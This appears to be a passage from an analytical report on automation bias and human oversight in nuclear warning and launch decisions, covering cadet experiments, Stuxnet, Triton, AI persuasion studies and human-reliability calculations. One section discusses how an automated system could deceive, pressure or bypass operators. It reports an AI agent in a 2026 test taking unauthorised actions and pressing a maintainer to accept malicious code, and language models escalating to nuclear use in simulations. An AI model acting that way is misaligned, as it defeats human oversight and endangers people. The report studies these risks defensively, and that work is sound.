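Military officers might defer to machines less than the public because of their training, or more because they are used to following procedures. Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

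| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice, as the text reports it | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer after advice, as the summary tables report it | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
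| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Kahn and colleagues do not explain why the text and the summary tables give different rates for changed answers. Including the rounds without advice would lower the tables' figures only to about 12% and 20%, so that can't fully explain the difference. The text's figures are roughly half the tables', and about half of the advice was wrong, so the text's figures may include only changes to a wrong answer. This is a guess, but on either count cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians did.

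The accuracy results are more useful. They cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, civilians followed it about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of it. The lower figures of 9.0% and 3.9% appear to come from dividing the same mistakes by all the rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

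Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how much an adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. In a nuclear command post it could also be a risk, because the warning system would presumably come with assurances of extensive testing, and an officer who responds to such assurances would be least likely to question it.

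The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. This result looks unreliable because the rounds counted seem to include those where people answered correctly at first and kept their answer when the AI agreed, which doesn't show aversion to algorithms. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44% of them with AI advice).

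It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. In their statistical model, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow its wrong advice after controlling for whether they were cadets. The cadets had volunteered and might have tried harder. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and in between many people had gained experience of chatbots that make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding had not changed enough to matter, but that seems doubtful for university-educated people in their early twenties.

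Like Stanislav Petrov, participants in the aircraft task had to judge an ambiguous signal quickly with a machine's assessment in front of them, but without the fear, the superior officers or the consequences. They also made up their own minds before they saw the AI's answer, while Petrov's first information was the machine's report of a missile. People who have already committed to an answer have a reason to defend it, so the experiment may understate how much people defer when the machine's answer comes first. It could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice.

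### The minutes before a launch order

A false warning of nuclear attack would leave people very little time to think independently. Figures from past alarms and Bruce Blair's account of the launch procedure allow a rough estimate of that time for a missile that arrives in 30 minutes, if satellites detect it within about a minute.

| Minutes after the enemy launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motor |
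| 1 to 7 | Officers compare sensors and confer, if they take as long as they did in November 1979 |
| 7 to 25 | Staff reach the president and brief him, and he decides |
| 25 to 30 | The war room sends the order, crews turn their keys and the missiles leave |
| 30 | The first warheads land |

The 18 minutes in the third row are an upper limit. Staff might need several of those minutes to find the president and get his advisers on the line, and commanders would want to leave a margin for delays. If a missile from a nearby submarine arrived in 12 minutes, the same steps would leave the president no time. He would have to decide before the officers had finished checking, or wait until after the first explosions.

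Artificial intelligence could save some of this time. If software cut the officers' assessment from six minutes to two, the president could have four more minutes to think. But software can't make a missile appear on ground radar any sooner. If AI makes officers confident enough to brief the president from satellite data alone, they will save time by skipping the radar check.

Leaders would also have to spend the extra minutes thinking. Military planners might instead treat faster warning as a reason to plan a faster response, especially if they believed an enemy was doing the same.

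### Where AI could enter warning and planning

Armed forces already use AI decision-support systems, which give a person an assessment or recommendation to accept or reject. Kahn and colleagues list uses such as recognising patterns, identifying friendly and enemy forces, and suggesting courses of action. These are mostly for conventional war, but similar software could help with nuclear warning and planning.

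AI could help catch the kinds of error that caused past false alarms in early warning systems. Software could have calculated in advance when sunlight might reflect off clouds above Montana into a Soviet satellite's sensor, and warned Petrov that this might happen during his shift. In June 1980, a program comparing the command posts' screens could have detected within seconds that they showed different attacks. Neither would have required advanced AI. A more capable system could check for many such inconsistencies at once without getting tired.

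There has never been a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would probably have to train a warning system partly on simulations. A system trained this way might have classified the simulated attack of November 1979 as real with very high confidence.

AI could also make it harder for officers to compare sensors by combining their readings into one answer. A screen showing a 97% probability of attack is easier to read than several streams of raw data, but an officer who sees only the percentage can't tell whether two sensors agree or one faulty sensor has dominated the result. An AI warning gives officers one more source to compare if they keep direct access to the sensors, but leaves them with much less to compare if it replaces that access.

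Automation could also reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that an American Army corps using Maven, a targeting system, used 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. A much smaller team is less likely to include somebody who happens to know that a particular building is a school, although most of the 2,000 were probably not there to question targets, and some may have introduced errors.

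In planning, AI could draft options for the president and estimate their consequences. This could widen his choice. The one-page menu he has now mostly lists ready-made attacks, and software might quickly work out a smaller response or show what he would lose by waiting. It could also narrow his choice if it ranks a strike first. Automation bias would be hard to detect here. Participants in the aircraft experiment could check the advice against the shape of a wing, but a president can't check an estimate of how an enemy will respond until after he has acted.

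### When informing a decision comes close to making it

A machine informs a decision when a person must still choose whether to act on its output, and executes a decision when its output causes the action directly. The distinction matters because a person can stop an error that has only informed a decision, as officers did in November 1979.

How much protection a human decision-maker gives depends on what that person can do with the machine's information. In June 1980, a duty officer received a false warning and alerted the bomber crews. Although a person gave the alert, his instructions made the result close to what an automatic system would have done. The Patriot operators were in a similar position because they had learned to trust their software and had little else to consult.

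Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best protection against automation bias is design that makes people question a system's output and check it for themselves. Procedures could require an officer to record an assessment from the raw data before seeing the AI's, as participants in the aircraft experiment did. A second officer could work from a different sensor without hearing the first officer's opinion. Both measures take time, so commanders with little warning would be tempted to drop them.

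Keeping machines out of the decision wouldn't guarantee independent judgement either. The crew of the Vincennes misled their captain, Rogers, about the aircraft's altitude, which the computer had right. After the disaster, Crowe and Fogarty both suggested showing altitude on the ship's large screens, which would have let Rogers check what people were telling him. A direct view of the sensor data might be just as valuable to a president, whose information has usually passed through several people.

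### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might also advise on military plans. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), from King's College London, tested leading models in simulated nuclear crises. It found that they reasoned in sophisticated ways and resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time.

The figure is a good reason not to let such a model control a weapon, but it is weaker evidence that human leaders would start a nuclear war. Leaders have faced many crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons. A model in a simulation has no country or family to lose, and a game's designer can make nuclear use more or less attractive through the scenario and the choices it offers. *AI Arms and Influence* cites an earlier study that compared expert humans with language models in wargames and found differences in their behaviour.

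Small changes in a question can also affect what a model chooses. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, cites research showing that models are sensitive to prompt formatting and unreliable at multiple-choice questions. A percentage from one set of simulations may therefore depend as much on the wording as on the model.

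The simulations are more relevant to how a model might influence the people it advises. If officers used a model to draft options in a crisis, and it tended to escalate, they might see more aggressive plans than they would have written. A game between models cannot show whether officers would accept those plans. The aircraft experiments suggest that people would often reject bad advice, but participants there were looking at wings and tails, and a well-argued case for a nuclear strike would be much harder to check. A more direct test would give experienced officers a model's recommendation in a simulated crisis and compare their choices with those of officers who decided without one.

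## Can an automated system deceive, pressure or go around the operators?

A program can lead an officer to a bad decision by accident, if its advice is mistaken. It could also mislead the officer on purpose, operate the equipment itself, or get somebody else to act. People have already used software to deceive and bypass the staff of industrial plants, and recent experiments have measured how well AI systems persuade. Each approach has different requirements, and all of them would be hard to carry out against a missile silo.

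| Route | What it needs in general | What a Minuteman launch would need |
|---|---|---|
| Going around the operator | A connection to the equipment, with no gap that only a person can close | A path to the equipment at the silo, and the unlock code |
| Deceiving the operator | Control over everything the operator checks | False data from both satellites and radars, or an order with the right codes |
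| Persuading, pressing or paying people | Contact with people who have access | The president, or war room officers who hold the codes |

### Normal readings at Natanz

A program called Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant, while the engineers' screens showed nothing wrong. It probably entered the plant's computers in late 2007, and nobody discovered it until 2010. The journalist Kim Zetter (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Fully Operational* that one version closed valves until the gas pressure in some centrifuges could reach five times its normal level. The screens still showed open valves and normal pressure. Stuxnet also disabled the safety system that should have shut the machines down.

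The engineers were supervising the centrifuges and could have stopped them at any time, but their screens showed nothing wrong. They knew that centrifuges were failing, but the controllers' software also looked normal when they inspected it. A pressure gauge that didn't pass its reading through a computer might have helped them more than extra authority.

The damage was also easy to mistake for ordinary wear. Up to ten percent of these centrifuges broke each year, according to officials quoted by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that studies nuclear programmes. The Institute found that a major problem affected at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, between November 2009 and late January 2010. Because so many centrifuges broke anyway, it is hard to tell how much of the damage Stuxnet caused.

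People put a great deal of work into designing Stuxnet. They needed to understand the control software, the centrifuges and the enrichment process, and they tested the attack on a copy of the equipment. Natanz had no direct connection to the internet, so, in Zetter's account, they also needed an insider to bring the program in. The attack did not, however, depend on anyone in the control room.

Stuxnet's designers wanted slow damage that would go unnoticed for years. Somebody faking a nuclear attack would want everyone to notice, and would need officers to believe the warning for only about 20 minutes. But officers at a warning centre can compare satellite data with radar data, while the readings at Natanz came through controllers that Stuxnet had altered.

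### A key in the wrong position

In 2017, intruders gained access to the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These computers are separate from the plant's ordinary controls and shut the plant down if, for example, the temperature or pressure becomes dangerous. The British government said the plant was in Saudi Arabia, and earlier reports had identified it as the Petro Rabigh refinery, according to Hart Energy. The intruders' software became known as Triton or Trisis.

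Each controller had a physical key switch. The "run" position was supposed to prevent changes to the controller's program, while the "program" position allowed them. Investigators at a security company found that somebody had left the switch in "program" while the plant was operating, according to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017). SecurityWeek reported that the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, warned customers against doing this because the malware could deliver its payload only with the switch in that position.

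The key could help keep an intruder out, but turning it back would not have stopped the malware once it was inside. An official analysis quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2018) found that Triton could then make changes whatever position the switch was in. The key was evidently an input that software read, not an interlock.

A missile crew's key is harder to misuse in this way. It authorises one action at one moment and stays in a safe the rest of the time, so a crew is unlikely to leave it turned by accident. The plant's key gave a standing permission that anyone with access could use until somebody turned the key back. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) advised plants to audit their keys regularly and to display an alarm whenever a switch is in "program".

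No operator stopped the Triton malware. The FBI says that bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, several controllers detected it, and the plant shut down automatically. The *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) says that a check on the controller's code had failed. An American indictment, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, alleges that a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute and his accomplices meant the plant to run unsafely while appearing normal, but caused two emergency shutdowns instead. Prosecutors have not proved these accusations in court.

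In this case a human physical control failed and an automatic safeguard worked, but only because the attackers made mistakes that a more careful programmer or a more capable AI system might have avoided. Even so, disabling a safety system does not cause an accident unless something else in the plant also goes wrong. Dragos judged that the attack would be difficult to repeat elsewhere because every plant's safety system is different. Causing physical damage would also take detailed knowledge of the plant, which an intruder probably could not get from its network alone.

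### How persuasive is AI?

A program needs access to a control room's screens to deceive the operators, but it may need only a conversation to persuade somebody. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. Most of the researchers work at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

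In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders were skilled and had reason to try hard. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

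| Persuader | Average shift in opinion compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

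The AI's lead seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion.

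A person in a hurry could not check 37 claims in 14 minutes, so limiting how much a machine can send may be a simple defence. Launch orders are already too short to contain an argument, though they are kept short for other reasons.

In the fourth experiment, an AI and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade participants to give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

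Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

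Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. That is a large difference, but a trained officer with a launch key is in a very different position from these participants. They had volunteered to chat with a stranger, and changing their minds cost them at most £1. They only had to tick a different number on a scale, which is much easier than disobeying an order, and nobody asked them to break a rule, deceive a colleague or risk prison.

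Persuasion by an AI looks more dangerous at the top of the chain of command than at the bottom. A missile officer persuaded by an AI would still lack the unlock code and need a colleague to turn the other key. The AI would also have to reach the officer first, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive AI does not necessarily have access to the people it could persuade. Presidents and their advisers are probably easier to reach, since they talk to many people, read briefings and may use AI tools themselves. The president also has the authority to order a launch.

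Because the effects faded, officials have some protection against a slow campaign to change their views, though the researchers did not test whether repeated conversations would make the effects last. There is less protection against a single attempt at persuasion during a crisis, when a change of mind would have to last only until the president gave an order.

AI agents took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during several tests in 2026. In a test described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. AISI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. It also warned that, in several cases, the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. The maintainer's refusal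 is modest evidence that people can resist this kind of pressure. But an officer facing a missile warning has only minutes to decide, far less time than the days a software maintainer can take to examine a suspicious change.

### What isolation, codes and extra people add

Defenders can make all of this much harder for an attacker. An isolated network, for example, prevents a remote attack unless somebody carries the program in. Much civilian infrastructure lacks even this protection. Zetter describes a 2013 scan that found 30,000 systems open to remote control without a password, including two hydroelectric plants in New York. That count is old, but she told Congress that many of the weaknesses from Stuxnet's time remain.

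Isolation also changes the kind of help an attacker needs. At Natanz, the attackers had to find somebody with access to the plant, but that person did not need authority over the centrifuges. An AI system with money could hire a contractor for the same job. Guards, searches and limits on who may bring in equipment therefore protect a network as much as its software does.

Orders must also be authenticated, so a program that could write to a crew's screen still could not produce a valid order unless an attacker had stolen the codes or deceived the president.

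Several independent people and sensors are harder to deceive than one, provided the information reaches them separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a one in ten chance of corrupting the satellite data and an independent one in ten chance of corrupting the radar data. The chance of corrupting both is one in 100. But if one computer combines the two before officers see either, and the attacker has a one in ten chance of getting into that computer, the second sensor gives no extra protection against this attacker.

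The American warning system combines data from satellites and radars, according to the Congressional Research Service. Having both kinds of sensor protects officers from an intruder only if they can also see each sensor's data by a path the intruder has not reached, as officers at Strategic Air Command could in 1980.

Secrecy also makes an attack harder. Stuxnet's designers could practise on copies of the Iranian centrifuges, but a secret launch system would be much harder to copy. An untested attack is more likely to go wrong, as Triton did.

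An intruder who could never launch a missile might still help to start a war by breaking part of a nuclear command system. A refinery can shut down until engineers have investigated a problem, but nuclear forces have no equally safe state during a crisis. If warning satellites went silent or submarines lost contact with their headquarters, officers might think that an enemy was preparing to strike. According to the Congressional Research Service, defence officials have said that an adversary's attack on American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) during a conflict would be highly escalatory.

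### How exposed is nuclear command and control?

The public evidence about NC3 consists mostly of warnings, reassurances and announcements of reviews. The *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* from NTI, an advocacy group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, describes three ways a cyberattack could lead to nuclear use. An intruder could interfere with command systems, fake an attack warning, or disrupt communications so that a government could not be sure of controlling its weapons. The fact sheet gives no example of any of these happening.

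NTI also cites government auditors who found "mission critical cyber vulnerabilities" in nearly all the weapon systems the Pentagon was developing. The finding covers many kinds of weapons, so it is weak evidence about any particular part of NC3, but it suggests that being new does not make military equipment secure.

Old equipment can be safer because it contains little software. According to HSToday, officials responsible for American warheads told auditors that current models generally contain little information technology at risk, though these findings were preliminary. Warheads due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more.

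The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on maintaining and modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems between 2025 and 2034. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command systems and have looked to commercial technology for future improvements. Both changes could make NC3 more capable and harder to destroy in a physical attack, but they could also give an intruder more ways in, depending on how engineers separate the parts that carry launch orders from everything else.

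An attacker would first need information about these systems, and companies that work on nuclear weapons hold some of the relevant secrets. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that gaps in the oversight of these companies left "little assurance" that subcontractors were protecting sensitive information effectively.

American officials take the danger seriously. Federal law requires the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of NC3 every year, and Congress has ordered an independent review of risks that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent nuclear use. In January 2026, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General opened an audit of how well the department was reducing cyber risks to "high-risk" NC3 systems (*Project Announcement*, 2026). The announcement contains no findings and does not name the systems.

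Commanders' reassurances are hard to weigh. ExecutiveGov's *STRATCOM Commander Adm. Charles Richard* reports that Richard, then head of Strategic Command, assured senators that the network was secure and resilient. He added that he had to move it out of "legacy modes of operation" to keep up with the threat. He had access to classified assessments, so his opinion deserves some weight. But a commander responsible for deterrence would have good reason to sound confident in public even if he had doubts.

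Secrecy leaves the most important technical questions unanswered. Outsiders do not know whether software alone could carry a forged order all the way to a missile's firing circuit, or whether a physical gap would stop it. They do not know whether officers can still see raw data from each sensor if the main warning display fails. No intrusions are publicly known, but outsiders cannot tell whether none happened, nobody noticed them, or the government kept them secret. Publishing the answers would help attackers, but secrecy means the public has to trust the organisations that ran the checks at Minot and Malmstrom.

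American systems are only part of the problem, because nine countries have nuclear weapons. An attacker who wanted to start a nuclear war could target whichever country's warning system was easiest to deceive.

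## How reliable is a human operator, in numbers?

Refineries and chemical plants rely on people to answer alarms, so their engineers have to estimate how often those people fail. No government has published a similar figure for the people in a nuclear launch chain. The industrial figures are still a useful starting point for estimating how much protection one trained person adds, and how much of that protection is lost when two people rely on the same information.

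### What a plant can assume about its operator

A safeguard's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails when it is needed. Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years without a safeguard. A safeguard with a probability of failure on demand of 0.1 would reduce that to about once a century.

The British safety regulator, HSE, says engineers typically assume an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the right action one time in ten. One in 100 may be achievable if the plant takes exceptional care over its alarms, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them. HSE does not accept a lower failure rate than that for a person. Automatic safety systems can be much more reliable, and the international standard IEC 61508 sorts them into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

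| Safeguard | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| Operator, typical | 1 in 10 |
| Operator, at best | 1 in 100 |
| Automatic system, SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| Automatic system, SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Automatic system, SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Automatic system, SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

A typical operator is therefore only as reliable as the weakest automatic system in the table. The figure of one in ten is fairly old, but HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in December 2020, still uses it as a threshold. If a plant claims a failure probability of 0.1 or higher for an alarm and the person answering it, the safeguard is classed as "low integrity". If the plant claims a lower probability, the whole arrangement, including the operator, has to meet the standard for safety instrumented systems.

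Some engineers doubt that operators deserve even this much credit. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether plants do enough to ensure that an operator has a 90% chance of success. According to *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), some companies give no credit to a human safeguard, partly because human error rates are hard to measure at a particular site. The credit also depends on time. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that takes into account how long the operator has to respond and how long the decision and corrective action take. The tool can show whether a failure probability of 0.1 is justified, but a claim of 0.01 is beyond its scope.

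The reliability of equipment is easier to measure than that of operators. Suppose a valve sticks about once in 50 years and staff test it every year. On average, it will stick halfway between two tests, so it will be stuck without anyone knowing for about half a year in every 50. Its probability of failure on demand is therefore about 0.01, and testing it twice as often would halve that. Plants can also test operators with drills, but someone who responds correctly to an alarm in a drill may not do so when tired, frightened or busy with other alarms.

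The industrial figures don't transfer directly to nuclear launch. The dangerous mistake for a plant operator is usually failing to act on a real alarm, while for a launch officer or president it is usually acting on a false one. People might be more reliable at avoiding a mistaken launch than at closing a valve, because doing nothing is easy, but missile crews might be less reliable because they train to carry out orders quickly. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) contains the closest industrial parallel. It lists as one benefit of human operators that they can diagnose false alarms and so avoid shutting down a plant unnecessarily.

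### One in a billion, for the warhead

The American government does publish numerical limits for accidents involving the warheads themselves. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), last changed in 2021, sets these limits for warheads before launch:

- In normal storage and operation, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime.
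- In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure.
- If the high explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

The limits on premature detonation cover only malfunctions of the warhead's own components when it has received no signals except specified ones, such as monitoring signals. They exclude detonations caused by someone sending the arming signal by mistake.

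In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the Sandia engineer Jason Weaver traces these limits to Carl Walske, a Pentagon official who set them in 1968. Until then, it was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, and to a year or a weapon's lifetime. Some agencies assumed an accident had already happened when they calculated the risk, while others included the chance of the accident. Whether a limit covers one weapon or all of them makes a large difference. With 4,000 warheads, a limit of one in a billion for each allows a total risk of about four in a million over their lifetimes.

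Nobody can test a weapon enough times to demonstrate a risk of one in a million, and Sandia's engineers found too few accidents for useful statistics, so they changed the design. A mechanical switch called a strong link blocks the arming signal unless it receives a complex pattern that is not stored in the weapon. A wrong pattern locks the switch permanently in the safe position. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails before the strong link in an accident, for instance by melting in a fire. Two independent safeguards that each fail one time in 1,000 give a combined risk of one in a million, and three give one in a billion. Weaver warns that this multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, which is harder to achieve as a design becomes more complex.

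Some kinds of accidental launch also have published probability limits. The U.S. Air Force's *Design, Evaluation, Troubleshooting, and Maintenance Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994) required the chance of an inadvertent programmed launch to be below one in a trillion per missile over the system's lifetime. The limit for accidental ignition of the missile's motor was one in ten million. These figures covered equipment faults, and the entry for authorisation was "none". The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) still includes a table of numerical limits. It also requires a design that stops any one operator from sending the authorisation and launch command.

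None of these limits covers a launch that people order by mistake. Engineers can test a strong link by burning and crushing it in a laboratory, but they can't repeatedly put a president through what he believes is a real attack. The risk also depends on how often false alarms happen and how tense relations are at the time, which designers don't control. Strategic Command measures how likely crews are to carry out a valid order, but this covers only obedience, and the Nautilus Institute notes that the results are classified.

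### Two people reading one screen

The two-person rule reduces human error less when one person's error makes the other's more likely, as it often does. Specialists call this dependence. If each person errs one time in 100 and their errors are unrelated, both will err together only one time in 10,000. With dependence, both will err together more often than that.

The standard way to allow for this comes from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Swain and Guttmann wrote in 1983 and which engineers also know as NUREG/CR-1278. If *p* is each person's chance of error, the chance that the second person errs after the first has done so is:

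P(second errs | first errs) = *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*

The weight *a* is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the second person always repeats the first person's error. The handbook gives three levels in between. The table uses an illustrative *p* of 0.01, which is HSE's best case for a plant operator.

| Dependence | *a* | Chance the second errs if the first has | Chance that both err | Chance of at least one joint failure in ten alarms |
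|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *p* | 0.0001 | 0.1% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 0.0006 | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 0.0015 | 1.5% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + *p*)/2 | 0.005 | 5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 9.6% |

At high dependence, adding a second person only halves the risk. The results are worse if each person errs one time in ten, the figure HSE gives as typical. The chance that both people fail together on at least one of ten alarms is then about 10% with no dependence and about 43% with high dependence.

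Better training for each person reduces the risk of a joint error less when the two people's errors are dependent. If training cuts each person's error rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the chance that both err falls a hundredfold if their errors are independent, but only about tenfold at moderate dependence. Most of the remaining risk in the dependent case comes from what the two people have in common.

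Two people who read the same screen share a major source of error. Suppose a false display causes nine in ten of the first person's errors and always misleads the second person too. Then *a* is 0.9, and the chance that both err is about 0.009, only slightly lower than the 0.01 for one person alone.

The handbook's analysts choose a level of dependence by considering factors such as how closely two tasks are related and how near they are in space and time. Two missile officers share a room and a message, so their dependence is probably high if the message is wrong, because it would mislead them both. Their dependence should be much lower if one of them wants to launch without orders, because the other need not share that intention. The two-person rule therefore protects much better against a rogue officer than against a mistaken order.

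The weights are uncertain. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Yang and Park estimated *a* from errors that student operators made while starting up a simulated nuclear reactor. The eight pairs of actions they list gave values between about 20% and 100%, all higher than the handbook's moderate level of 14%.

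These estimates are preliminary and could be too high. Each is based on 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. All eight pairs had at least one joint failure, and a pair with none would have given an estimate of zero. The same student performed both actions, so the results are only indirect evidence about two people. In the study's statistical model, *a* was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different parts of the control interface, which fits the problem of the shared screen.

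The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has developed a newer model of how a first failure changes the situation for the person who acts next. This seems to suit a warning centre better than picking one of five levels, because an officer who wrongly confirms an attack changes what everyone after him believes.

### What five alarms can prove

The historical record can't tell us which of these error rates is right. Suppose that every serious false alarm has the same chance, *q*, of leading to a launch. The chance of getting through five alarms without a launch is (1 − *q*)⁵. Statisticians usually reject a value of *q* if it would make the observed record less than 5% likely, so the highest value they would accept is:

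*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

Five alarms without a launch are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure chance of up to about 45% per alarm. They are also compatible with a chance of one in a million, so the true figure may be far below 45%.

A longer record would be more informative, but ruling out even modest failure rates takes a surprising number of successes.

| To show, with 95% confidence, that the failure chance is below | Alarms needed with no failures |
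|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

Counting less serious alarms would add little to the record, because a warning that officers dismiss on the first call is little evidence of how they would handle a convincing one. If each of the 147 calls about possible threats that Hart and Goldwater counted had been a real test, the upper limit would drop to about 2%. Even the five best-known alarms were not equally convincing, so treating them as five identical tests already overstates the evidence.

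### What would make people more reliable

The dependence formula also shows where improvements would help. If *f* is the number of serious false alarms per year, and two people have to be wrong for a launch to follow, the yearly chance of a mistaken launch is roughly:

*f* × *p* × [*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*]

A designer can try to reduce false alarms, each person's error rate or the dependence between people's errors, or can add another safeguard that would also have to fail before a catastrophe.

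Separate sources of information, such as a different sensor for each officer, reduce dependence. With *p* held at 0.01, going from high to low dependence cuts the chance of a joint error by a factor of more than eight. HSE similarly recommends that where a plant needs more than one automatic protective system, the systems should differ in technology, construction, manufacturer or software so that one fault is less likely to disable them all. AI that merges the sensors' data would undo the separation between the officers' sources. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may also create false confidence in the information leaders use to understand a situation.

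Hardware interlocks, like those on the radiotherapy machines that preceded the Therac-25, don't depend on anyone's judgement. An interlock that fails one time in 1,000, independently of the software, cuts the risk of a software-caused launch a thousandfold. It doesn't prevent a launch that people order by mistake, because they will supply the keys and codes it requires. Designers could build an interlock that stays locked unless two kinds of sensor both indicate an attack, but it might also block retaliation after an enemy had destroyed the sensors. Commanders would probably demand an override, which a frightened leader could then use.

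More time should lower each person's error rate and allow data to arrive from more sensors. It may be the most valuable improvement for a president, but redesigning a control room can't add much time. Governments can gain time mainly by keeping forces that can survive an attack, such as submarines, and by dropping plans to launch on warning.

Drills are a less expensive way to measure officers' reliability. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* says that any independent safeguard must be kept in practice and proven to provide its claimed reliability. By that standard, officers who are supposed to catch a machine's mistakes need practice with a machine that makes them. A warning centre could insert wrong assessments into exercises without telling the crew which ones were wrong. If officers passed 29 such tests in a row, this would support a failure rate below one in ten under exercise conditions.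 The drills would also need to include correct warnings, or officers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. They would have to run on equipment well separated from the live system, given what happened at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in November 1979.

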